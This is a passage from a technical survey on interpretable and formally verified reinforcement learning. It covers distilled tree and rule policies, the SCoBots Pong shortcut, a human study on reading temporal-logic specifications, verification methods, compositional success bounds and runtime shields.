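In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure both of the things Lipton asked about. They rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that spells out every operation. They then used the time the program takes to make one decision as a proxy for the work of reproducing that decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

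One of their examples is a program for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With position *p* and velocity *v*, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at *p* = −0.5, a car moving right at *v* = 0.02 gets scores of about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce these decisions. But the strategy, roughly to push in the direction the car is already moving, isn't written anywhere, so the reader has to work it out.

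Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 such policies by *distillation*, which fits a small tree, formula or network to the actions that a large, well-performing network takes in many states. Distillation works better when those states come from running the small policy itself, probably because the training then also covers what to do after its mistakes. On simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the large network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average, and none solved the submarine game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers.

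No single format was best, so a designer can't assume that a tree is the most readable choice for every task. Trees needed less time per decision than networks, but networks could be quicker to read in full. The best compromise between score and readability was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

These measures are easy to obtain and consistent, and Kohler and colleagues report that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. But they did not test any readers themselves. Running time and file size also don't reflect whether a variable has a meaningful name, which matters a great deal to a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the stronger claim that people can explain and edit its distilled trees.

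### A Pong player that ignored the ball

The best-known discovery made by reading such a policy comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named quantities through which all information has to pass before the system decides. Their agents, called SCoBots, have several in a row:

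1. An object detector lists the objects in the image with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree selects the action from these relations and properties.

The tree is distilled from a small network that learned by trial and error. The finished tree plays the game itself, so the path through it faithfully explains each move, given the objects the detector reported.

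In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and the agent has to get the ball past its opponent. The agents scored 17.2 points on average, above the human reference of 14.6. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed one decision through the tree, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the paddles and very little on the ball.

They then looked more closely at the opponent and found that it always follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

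To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. The deep networks' importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, had provided no such warning. They had marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a good player.

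Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The retrained agent scored 17.5 points and could now also play against an invisible opponent.

This is strong evidence that reading a policy can reveal a fault even when the policy scores well. The tree only suggested the explanation, and it took the test with the invisible opponent to confirm it. Anyone could have run that test on a deep network without a tree, but they would first have had to think of hiding the opponent.

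Readable concepts also made it easier to write new rewards, though not necessarily correct ones. In Skiing, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags while descending a slope. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distances to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The agent with both rewards averaged about −6,500, compared with about −23,000 for an agent without guidance and −4,300 for the human reference. The first reward's formula was short and clear, but its effect became apparent only when an agent trained with it.

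The experiments also avoided most of the perception problem, because the positions came from the game's memory, not images. When Delfosse and colleagues added noise and a 5% chance of missing an object, performance fell noticeably in only one of nine games, but these agents chose their actions with neural networks instead of trees. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later built SCoBots end to end with components trained without supervision.

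Not all the trees are easy to read, either. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete SCoBots tree for Pong with about thirty tests. Some compare the paddle's height with the ball's. Others subtract the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning. At least four tests lead to the same move whatever their result. The moves are named "LEFT" and "RIGHT", although the paddle only moves up and down.

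### Logic rules, formulas and mixtures

Another approach is to write the policy as logical rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, in which a typical rule is that the agent should go right if it doesn't have the key and the key is on its right. Several rules can lead to the same movement, each for a different reason.

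NUDGE finds these rules by starting with very general ones and adding one condition at a time. It keeps the candidates that agree best with a neural network that already plays the game. Suppose that in some state the network gives jumping, going left and going right probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A rule that gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets an agreement of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. A rule that gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.17. NUDGE averages this agreement over many states, then gives the selected rules weights and adjusts those weights by trial and error.

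If the network relies on a shortcut like the one in Pong, rules that use the same shortcut will also agree closely with the network. Reading these rules can help people discover the shortcut, but rules can be readable without being sensible. The weights also make the rules harder to follow, because the action depends on all the relevant rules together. NUDGE therefore calculates how strongly each fact influenced each action.

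INSIGHT, from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), uses formulas instead of rules. It learns to extract object coordinates from images and uses them to score each action. The paper reports better results than other neurosymbolic systems on nine Atari games and a driving task. But INSIGHT's policy for Pong, as printed by Emunds and colleagues, has five formulas with about eighty terms, including squares and products of coordinates. The largest coefficient for the opponent's position is 2.8, compared with 0.15 for the ball's. If the coordinates are on the same scale, INSIGHT may have learned the same shortcut as the SCoBots, but terms can cancel each other out, so nobody could be sure without testing the policy with the opponent hidden.

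INSIGHT also has a large language model describe the policy and individual decisions in ordinary English for people who can't read the formulas. This brings back the problem Rudin described, because the language model writes its description separately and may leave out or invent reasons. The paper leaves a quantitative evaluation of these explanations to future work.

BlendRL, by Shindo and colleagues, combines logical rules with a neural policy and switches between them. The neural policy can handle situations that no good rules cover. Emunds and colleagues object that this policy only maximises the game's reward, so a reader cannot tell what its actions are meant to achieve while it is in control.

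### Fewer rules over larger skills

Rules for single movements multiply quickly. Emunds and colleagues therefore apply rules only to the choice of skill and leave the movements to neural networks. They call the upper level a *meta-policy* and the system NEXUS. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The complete meta-policy is:

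1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The program rechecks these rules at every step. A second version uses rules only to determine which skills are allowed, and a learned network then chooses among them. The table gives the average scores that Emunds and colleagues report and, where they counted it, the size of the readable part.

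| System | What chooses | Readable part for Seaquest | Score, Seaquest | Score, Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a neural baseline | A network | None | 915 | 550 |
| NUDGE | Weighted rules | 16 rules, 46 conditions | 47 | 1,522 |
| BlendRL | Rules or a network | Not counted | 2,139 | 1,956 |
| SCoBots, uncorrected | A decision tree | Not counted | 1,055 | 2,777 |
| NEXUS, rules only | Rules | 4 rules, 4 conditions | 2,229 | 1,030 |
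| NEXUS, rules and network | Rules, then a network | 2 rules, 3 conditions | 2,186 | 909 |

The scores vary widely between runs, and the SCoBots scores come from the original paper rather than a new test. Even so, the results show that the most readable system in a game need not be the weakest. In Seaquest, all of these agents still score far below the human reference of about 20,000.

The difference in size overstates NEXUS's advantage. Emunds and colleagues calculate that a person has to check 23.6 conditions on average to work out one decision by NUDGE, and 3 for NEXUS. But NUDGE's rules determine each movement, including when to turn and fire, while NEXUS's rules determine only which skill is active. If oxygen is low and an enemy is directly above, a reader of NEXUS's rules knows that the submarine will try to surface, but not whether it will steer around the enemy. The count also treats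 `enemy_closeby` as one condition, although it depends on a distance threshold that the rule doesn't show.

In the version with the additional network, even the choice of skill is only partly predictable. The rules allow the agent to surface when oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, but it did so in only about 70% of those steps. People can't tell from the rules what it was doing in the other 30%.

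Short rules helped the people who built the system. A language model drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game manuals as ordinary code, which let Emunds and colleagues correct thresholds, reorder rules and simplify rewards. They point out that four conditions fit easily within human working memory, but they leave it to future work to study whether other people understand the agents.

### What happened when people read specifications

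Researchers seldom test claims of readability on readers. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. None of the 25 relevant papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers and others from research groups that work with formal logic. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a specification could require a distance to stay above a certain value from step 10 to step 20.

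The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which did not move. Each participant first received an introduction and practice questions with feedback. They then judged 30 specifications, each with a starting position, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
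- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plans satisfy the specification but lose.

The specifications appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants received more money for more correct answers.

Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, compared with 33% for guessing at random among the three options. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have done better, with about 50%.

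Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but they usually made the more dangerous mistake of accepting those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, without checking whether another could lose. A safety reviewer who worked this way would approve a specification because it permits safe behaviour, even though it also permits an accident.

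Participants preferred English text to formulas but did not get significantly better results with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty. People who knew formal methods did better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident in both their right and wrong answers.

The study doesn't show that trained assessors would do equally badly, because most participants were new to the task. The researchers say they don't apply the result directly to real robots. A list of four rules may also be much easier to judge than a temporal formula. But the specifications were short by engineering standards, at 17 to 49 symbols, and a real robot would usually need longer ones.

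People find it easier to judge a single sequence of events. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers decided whether one sequence satisfied a formula. These participants were right more often, though they had only two possible answers and all knew the logic already. An accident investigator has a similar task, because the sequence has already happened, but an assessor who certifies a system has to consider every sequence that the specification allows.

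Siu and colleagues therefore recommend showing examples of the resulting behaviour next to the specification, asking people to choose the valid specification from several, and training them to find violations. A program that searches for a losing plan would address the problem more directly, because it would not stop at the first winning plan.

### Inspecting the network itself

People can't learn how the concept extractor or the skills work by reading the rules. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the parts inside a trained network compute. They can use a *probe*, a small program trained to read a particular concept from the network's internal values. Andreoni and colleagues trained a probe to read concepts from LeWorldModel. It scored perfectly on single images, but this does not prove that the network used those concepts when it predicted what would happen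 next. Researchers can test that by changing an internal value and checking whether the output changes.

This kind of experiment can reveal faults that do not appear in the rules. In the car example, the stopping rule is correct, but the extractor reports `red_light` for pedestrians. If an inspector edits the pedestrian out of the picture and `red_light` becomes false, the grounding is wrong. Examining the extractor's internal values could then show which image features it had combined.

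Rules list every condition that can directly affect the decisions they control. The four Seaquest rules do not mention missiles, so missiles can directly affect the choice of skill only if the definition of one of the conditions includes them, which a programmer can check. The networks that steer the submarine cannot be checked this way, because finding no sign that a network represents missiles does not show that missiles have no effect on it.

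The two methods also work well together. If `door_open` is true while the door is closed, an investigator can trace that output back through the concept extractor. A skill usually has no named values between the subgoal and the motor command, so the investigator has to find out which internal values affect the movement before asking what they represent.

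## What can be proved about the system before it is used?

In the capture-the-flag study, people tended to approve a specification once they had found one plan that won the game. In verification, a program instead searches for behaviour that breaks the specification, and the proof is complete only when the program has ruled out all such behaviour. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs somebody has tried, a proof covers every run possible in a model, including runs nobody thought of.

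### The three ingredients of a proof

A proof needs a model of the world, a specification and a checking method. The model defines which states the system can start in and which states can follow each action. The specification defines which sequences of states are acceptable. The checking method either proves that every sequence in the model is acceptable or returns a *counterexample*, which is an unacceptable sequence. Some methods can also end without an answer.

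The model and the method differ from level to level:

| What engineers check | Model | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan | The operators | Model checking |
| Neural skill | Equations of motion and the network's weights | Reachability analysis |
| Skill rewritten as a decision tree | Equations of motion and the tree | A solver for logical and numerical constraints |
| Concept extractor | A set of possible images and the network's weights | Bounds on the network's outputs |

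### Checking the symbolic plan

*Model checking* tests every state that the model can reach. In Two Rooms, for example, the specification G ¬(`in_goal_room` ∧ `door_closed`) means that the agent is never in the goal room while the door is closed. Of the three operators, only `press_button` is possible from the initial state, then only `cross_door`, then only `walk_to_goal`. This gives four reachable states, and none of them violates the specification, which completes the proof. The work grows quickly with more predicates. Thirty predicates allow more than a billion combinations, although model checkers can often treat large groups of states together.

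Such a proof depends entirely on the operators. Suppose an engineer adds `on_lava` to the vocabulary but forgets to update the operators. The agent starts on safe ground and no operator makes `on_lava` true, so the model checker will prove that the agent never touches lava. The proof is logically valid, but it doesn't show that the real agent avoids lava, because the operators don't record which actions put it there.

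Operators can also have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. The symbolic model is then a *Markov decision process*, and standard algorithms can calculate the highest probability of reaching the goal that any choice of skills can achieve.

### Checking a neural skill

*Reachability analysis* starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region, the skill is safe in the model for that number of steps.

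Suppose a robot moves along a corridor towards a wall at position 4. Its controller is a single artificial neuron, which sets the length of the next step to max(0, 2 − 0.5*x*), where *x* is the robot's position. The robot starts somewhere between 0 and 1, so its first step is between 1.5 and 2 long. Adding the shortest step to the lowest starting position and the longest step to the highest puts the robot between 1.5 and 3. Repeating the calculation puts it between 2 and 4.25 after the second step, so this method cannot rule out a collision.

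In fact, each step covers exactly half the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the wall. The estimate is too wide because it combines a start at position 1 with the longer step that the robot would take only from position 0. Methods like this are *sound* but *incomplete*, meaning they never approve a system that is unsafe in the model but may fail to approve a safe one. More precise methods track which step belongs to which position, but they need more computing time.

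Since the estimates tend to widen with every step, long runs need a different argument. An *inductive invariant* is a region that the system cannot leave in one step from any point inside it, so a system that starts there stays there forever. In the corridor, "position below 4" is such a region. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) tests one candidate region on controllers with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The method proved the invariant for every size except 128 neurons per layer, where it showed that the system could leave the region. When the researchers changed the model and retrained the networks, the method proved the invariant for all sizes within seconds. A designer therefore can't transfer a proof from one trained network to another, even if the two differ only in size.

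Realistic sensors make verification harder. *Case Study* (2019) concerns a small racing car whose network steers using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. To keep verification manageable, the study assumes constant throttle and only 90-degree right turns, which makes the track effectively a square. For a spacecraft controller, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) describes splitting the argument into a sequence of simpler certificates that together guarantee the controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour.

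### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with something easier to check. The best-known early example is VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). VIPER distils a trained network into a decision tree over several rounds, each time adding to the training data the states that the current tree reaches.

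VIPER concentrates on states where a mistake would lower the expected score most. It weights each state by the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst action. A state where the worst action would reduce the expected score from 10 to 0 gets a weight of 10, while one where it would fall only to 9.9 gets 0.1. This keeps the trees small, so VIPER needed only 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, compared with 7,967 for the method without weights.

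Bastani and colleagues proved correctness for a simpler game, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to return a ball that bounces off the ceiling and side walls. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a round trip takes at most 40 steps. They therefore only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies to the next round trip. The ball, the paddle and the tree all follow linear rules within each region of the state space, so a standard solver can search for a counterexample.

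The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs: adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the controller never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

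The original network did not fail in the case the solver found, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. The proof therefore holds only if the tree itself controls the machine. It also assumes that the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle are known, so it doesn't cover a network that has to extract them from images.

In a second task, a moving cart had to keep a pole upright. A tree with three nodes was sufficient, and the proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a controller would bring the pole back to rest. Neither the tree nor the network would do so, although both had perfect scores, because the score only required the pole not to fall. The researchers obtained the proof only after training another tree from a classical controller.

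For VIPER's Pong decision tree, calculating how far a state can change before the action changes took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states of a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not offer the best compromise between size and performance. Tree size remains an obstacle for harder tasks. A simulated running robot needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still scored slightly below the neural network.

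### From single skills to a whole plan

Checking a plan of ten skills in one piece may be impossible even if each skill is manageable on its own. Engineers can instead verify the skills separately and combine the results, provided that two conditions hold for each skill *i*:

- From every permitted start state, the skill succeeds with probability at least 1 − δᵢ.
- Whenever it succeeds, it ends in a permitted start state of the next skill.

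The first skill succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ₁. Wherever it then ends, the second skill can start, and it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ₂. The probability that both succeed is therefore at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂). Continuing in the same way for *n* skills gives

P(plan succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δₙ) ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

The simpler bound on the right follows because (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) equals 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂, and the last term cannot be negative. The same step works for each further skill.

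The rule doesn't require the skills to fail independently. Because the first condition covers every permitted start state, earlier events can't lower the next skill's success rate below its guaranteed rate. This assumes that the state includes everything that affects the outcome. If a gripper weakens as it warms up, for example, the state has to include its temperature.

If a plan uses ten skills that each succeed 99% of the time, it succeeds at least 90.4% of the time. For the plan to succeed 99.9% of the time, each skill's failure probability δ can be at most about 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 attempts.

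### What trials can establish

If no proof is available for a skill, engineers can estimate δ from trials. If the true failure rate were δ, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below δ, engineers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which is about 3/δ. For δ = 0.0001, that is about 30,000 trials per skill. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 47,000. At one minute per trial, 30,000 trials take almost three weeks without a break, and testing ten skills one after another takes about seven months. The 95% confidence applies to each skill separately. For 95% confidence in all ten together, about 53,000 failure-free trials per skill would be enough.

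These trials also measure only the average failure rate over the start states that the testers used, while the chaining rule requires a limit on the failure rate from every permitted start state. Suppose a grasping skill always fails when the cup's handle faces the wall, and random testing produces that position once in 100,000 trials. There is a 74% chance that 30,000 trials will never include it. The test result, an average failure rate below 0.0001, is correct. But if the preceding skill leaves the cup in that position one time in ten, the plan will fail at least one time in ten.

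Engineers can avoid this by proving the result for the whole start set, or by testing each skill from the states in which the previous one leaves the robot. Testing is usually easier, but retraining an earlier skill makes the results out of date.

### Adding a term for misread predicates

The rule so far assumes that the system always knows which state it is in. Let ηᵢ be an upper limit on the probability that the concept extractor misreads a predicate on which step *i* depends. If every misreading counts as a failure, the bound becomes

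P(plan succeeds) ≥ 1 − [(δ₁ + η₁) + (δ₂ + η₂) + … + (δₙ + ηₙ)]

With ten skills, δ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the guarantee falls from 99.9% to 98.9%, and even perfect skills would raise it only to 99%. If each step depends on five predicates and the extractor gets each one wrong 1% of the time, η can be as high as 0.05, which would lower the guarantee to about 50%. Many misreadings are harmless, so the actual success rate may be much higher, but engineers would need further evidence to claim this.

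Measuring η requires a separate source of truth, such as human labels or another sensor. If the concept extractor is also used to determine whether a trial succeeded, its errors will distort the success count. Reasoning shortcuts make this worse because they make the extractor's errors systematic.

### Compositional methods in experiments

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) turned the chaining rule into a training method. The agent must cross a labyrinth with lava in some of its rooms, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of a different one. The designers specify where each of twelve skills starts and ends, and require an overall success rate of at least 95%. The program works backwards from this figure to the success rate each skill needs, then trains only the skills on its chosen route.

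At first the program chose the shortest route, which uses four skills and leads past the lava. One of these skills needed a success rate of 97% but was still at 88% when its training budget ran out. The program then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava, with five new skills that each needed a success rate of 99%. Since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, this was just enough to meet the system's target, which it did after training. The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, compared with about thirty million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because their method received the start and end points of the skills in advance.

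Neary and colleagues prove their theorem, but the success rates they use in it are estimates from 300 runs per skill, with randomly selected start states. Even 300 runs without a failure would only just support a success rate of at least 99% for one skill at 95% confidence. The researchers call the estimates rough, though sufficient for choosing a route. The experiments therefore demonstrate a good way to direct training but do not certify the finished agent. However, the model treats every failed skill as the end of the task, so a system that can recover might succeed more often than calculated.

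Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem of start states in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. Their system, DiRL, converts a specification such as "reach room A or room B, then room C, and always avoid the obstacle" into a graph in which each edge is a skill. It trains each skill from the states in which the earlier skills on the route end. Each edge has length −log *P*, where *P* is the skill's success probability. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a method for finding short routes can also search for reliable ones. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the complete plan's success probability is at least the product of the skills' probabilities.

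DiRL was tested in connected rooms, using networks with two layers of 30 neurons each, and on a simulated robot arm that picks up a block, using two layers of 256. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the specification, while the competing methods failed on the longer tasks in the rooms. The probabilities again come from sampling and apply only to the route on which DiRL trained the skills, so an engineer who rearranges the plan would need new measurements.

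Researchers have also applied the idea to proofs about the networks themselves. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, by Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, divides a car's route into track segments and assigns each a mode, such as going straight or turning. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also divides the problem by environmental conditions. One of its case studies uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system. TaxiNet uses a picture of an airport taxiway to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The researchers define one scenario of 20 time steps in bright light and another in darkness, and analyse how changes between them affect the safety of the whole system. The second case study, a simulated racing car, assumes that a component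 always identifies the current track segment correctly.

Composition can also help verify a single large network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits the task into smaller problems, mainly because verifying a large network whole takes too much memory. If the environment is unknown in advance, part of the analysis has to be done while the machine is running, as with the quadcopter in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025).

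### Proofs that include the perception network

To prove that a car brakes for stop signs, engineers need a formal definition of "stop sign", and nobody can write one in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) instead uses a second neural network, called a *specification network*, that only detects stop signs. A solver then tries to prove that the driving network brakes whenever the specification network detects a stop sign.

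Xie and colleagues experimented on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using much smaller networks than a real car would need. In the main traffic-sign test, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, the network under test had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of 5. The solver had 30 minutes for each check and ran out of time on only one benchmark. It proved that the traffic-sign networks always recognised a sign when the specification network did, and it found counterexamples to every other property it finished checking. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy any of these properties, and they suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs made the proofs possible.

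A proof that relies on a specification network can succeed without showing that the car is safe. If the specification network never detected a stop sign, the statement being proved would be true whatever the car did. The proof also succeeds if the specification network and the network being checked overlook the same faded signs. To avoid shared mistakes, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply such networks.

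Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, check larger networks together with the rules that use their outputs. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the outputs satisfy both rules is

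*p* = *p*(brake) + *p*(accelerate) × (1 − *p*(red light)) × (1 − *p*(car in front))

Suppose small changes to an image can move *p*(brake) between 0.6 and 0.8, *p*(accelerate) between 0.2 and 0.4, *p*(red light) between 0.5 and 0.7, and *p*(car in front) between 0.7 and 0.9. Then *p* is at least 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, the threshold that Manginas and colleagues use, so the system is *robust* for this image. The true minimum is 0.612, because the car must accelerate with probability 0.4 if it brakes with probability 0.6. As in the corridor example, the method loses some precision by ignoring this connection.

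The program carries such ranges through both networks and the rules in one calculation. Manginas and colleagues tested it on 240-by-320-pixel dashcam images with three colour channels, using two six-layer networks. The table shows how many test images the method proved robust when each input value may change by up to ε.

| Largest change, ε | Proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% | 0.09 s |
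| 0.00005 | 92.7% | 0.09 s |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% | 0.09 s |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% | 0.09 s |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.09 s |

The method is fast, whereas Marabou, an exact verifier, took 314 seconds per image just to check a small network that recognises single digits. But the changes in the table are tiny. If the input values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, four times the largest change tested. The guarantees therefore do not cover rain, glare or a dirty lens. The 0% in the last row means that the method proved nothing at that size, not that every image has a harmful change. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks specifically for verification would allow much larger changes.

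Their rules also compare the two networks only with each other. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the outputs satisfy both rules. The proof shows that small disturbances do not break the agreement between the networks, but it does not show that the detector has identified the light correctly.

### The gap between the model and the world

All of these proofs concern a model of the machine, so they may not hold for the machine itself. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) cites earlier findings that controllers verified as safe in simulation can still perform poorly in the real world. *CAREER*, Shoukry's summary of a research project on AI-controlled machines, raises the same problem and proposes methods for finding out why a verified system failed.

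Small differences between the model and the world can add up over a long task. Suppose that at every step, the model's probability for any possible result differs from the real one by at most ε. Over *T* steps, the probability of success can then differ by up to *T*ε. If ε is 0.0001 and the task takes 1,000 steps, a guaranteed 99.9% chance of success in the model becomes a guarantee of only 89.9% in the world. Engineers also have to estimate ε from real data, which requires testing the machine.

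The usual reply is that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can check them. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) propose writing a contract for each component that describes which inputs it may receive and which outputs it must then produce. If the system leaves the conditions in a contract, a monitor can report that the proof no longer applies. How well this works depends on the assumption:

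| Assumption | Can a monitor check it during use? |
|---|---|
| The car's throttle is constant | Yes, from the motor commands |
| Every turn is a 90-degree right turn | Mostly, from a map or laser scanner |
| The robot is in a permitted start state | Only as accurately as its sensors measure that state |
| The predicates match the world | Only with a second, independent source of information |
| The model includes everything that matters | No, except indirectly when something unexpected happens |

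The reply is convincing for the assumptions at the top of the table. If the throttle changes, engineers know exactly which part of the proof has failed. The reply is much weaker for the last two assumptions, which are the most closely connected to learned symbols. If the model has no predicate for a person's hand, as with the reaching skill described earlier, the robot can injure the person even when the proof is correct and every listed assumption holds.

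Testing alone does not remove this problem, because the tests can also leave out the hand. If the assumptions are written down, an assessor can at least compare them with the workplace before the robot arrives.

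## How are unsafe actions prevented while the system runs?

A check during operation can guard a network that is far too large to verify offline, because it only has to cover the next decision rather than every decision the network might ever make. But the check has to finish within a fraction of a second, and it needs the machine's current state as input.

### Why the check has to look ahead

Checking whether the next action causes an accident is not enough for a machine that can't stop at once. Suppose a vehicle with speed *v* is *d* cells from an obstacle. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, then moves as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if the distance falls to 0 or below.

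If the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on until it stands still. These add up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2, so the vehicle can avoid the obstacle exactly when *d* > *v*(*v* − 1)/2. With *d* = 5 and *v* = 2, it has these choices:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance must exceed | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
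| Speed up | 3 | 2 | 3 | No |

Speeding up does not cause an immediate crash, but it leaves the vehicle at speed 3 and distance 2, where even the hardest braking moves it two more cells, into the obstacle. A *shield* prevents this by blocking the speed-up while the vehicle can still avoid the obstacle.

Most machines have no such neat formula, but a program can calculate the safe states by elimination. Let *F* be the set of states that are not accidents, and let Post(*s*, *a*) contain every state that could follow action *a* in state *s*. The program starts with *W*₀ = *F* and repeats

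*W*ᵢ₊₁ = { *s* ∈ *W*ᵢ : some action *a* has Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ᵢ }

Each round removes the states in which every action could lead out of the current set. If the number of states is finite, the removals eventually end. The remaining set *W* is called a *fixed point* because another round would leave it unchanged. It is also the largest set within which the system can stay safe forever, since no round removes a state from which that is possible. The shield allows action *a* in state *s* only if Post(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

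With a top speed of 3, the first round removes the states with speed 2 at distance 1 and speed 3 at distances 1 and 2. The second round removes speed 3 at distance 3, because braking from there leads to speed 2 at distance 1, which the first round removed. The third round removes nothing, and the result agrees with the formula.

### Shields for learning systems

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for ordinary control programs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to agents that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their program combines a specification in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment into a game, in which the environment chooses what happens and the system chooses its actions. The set *W* contains the states from which the system can always avoid a violation.

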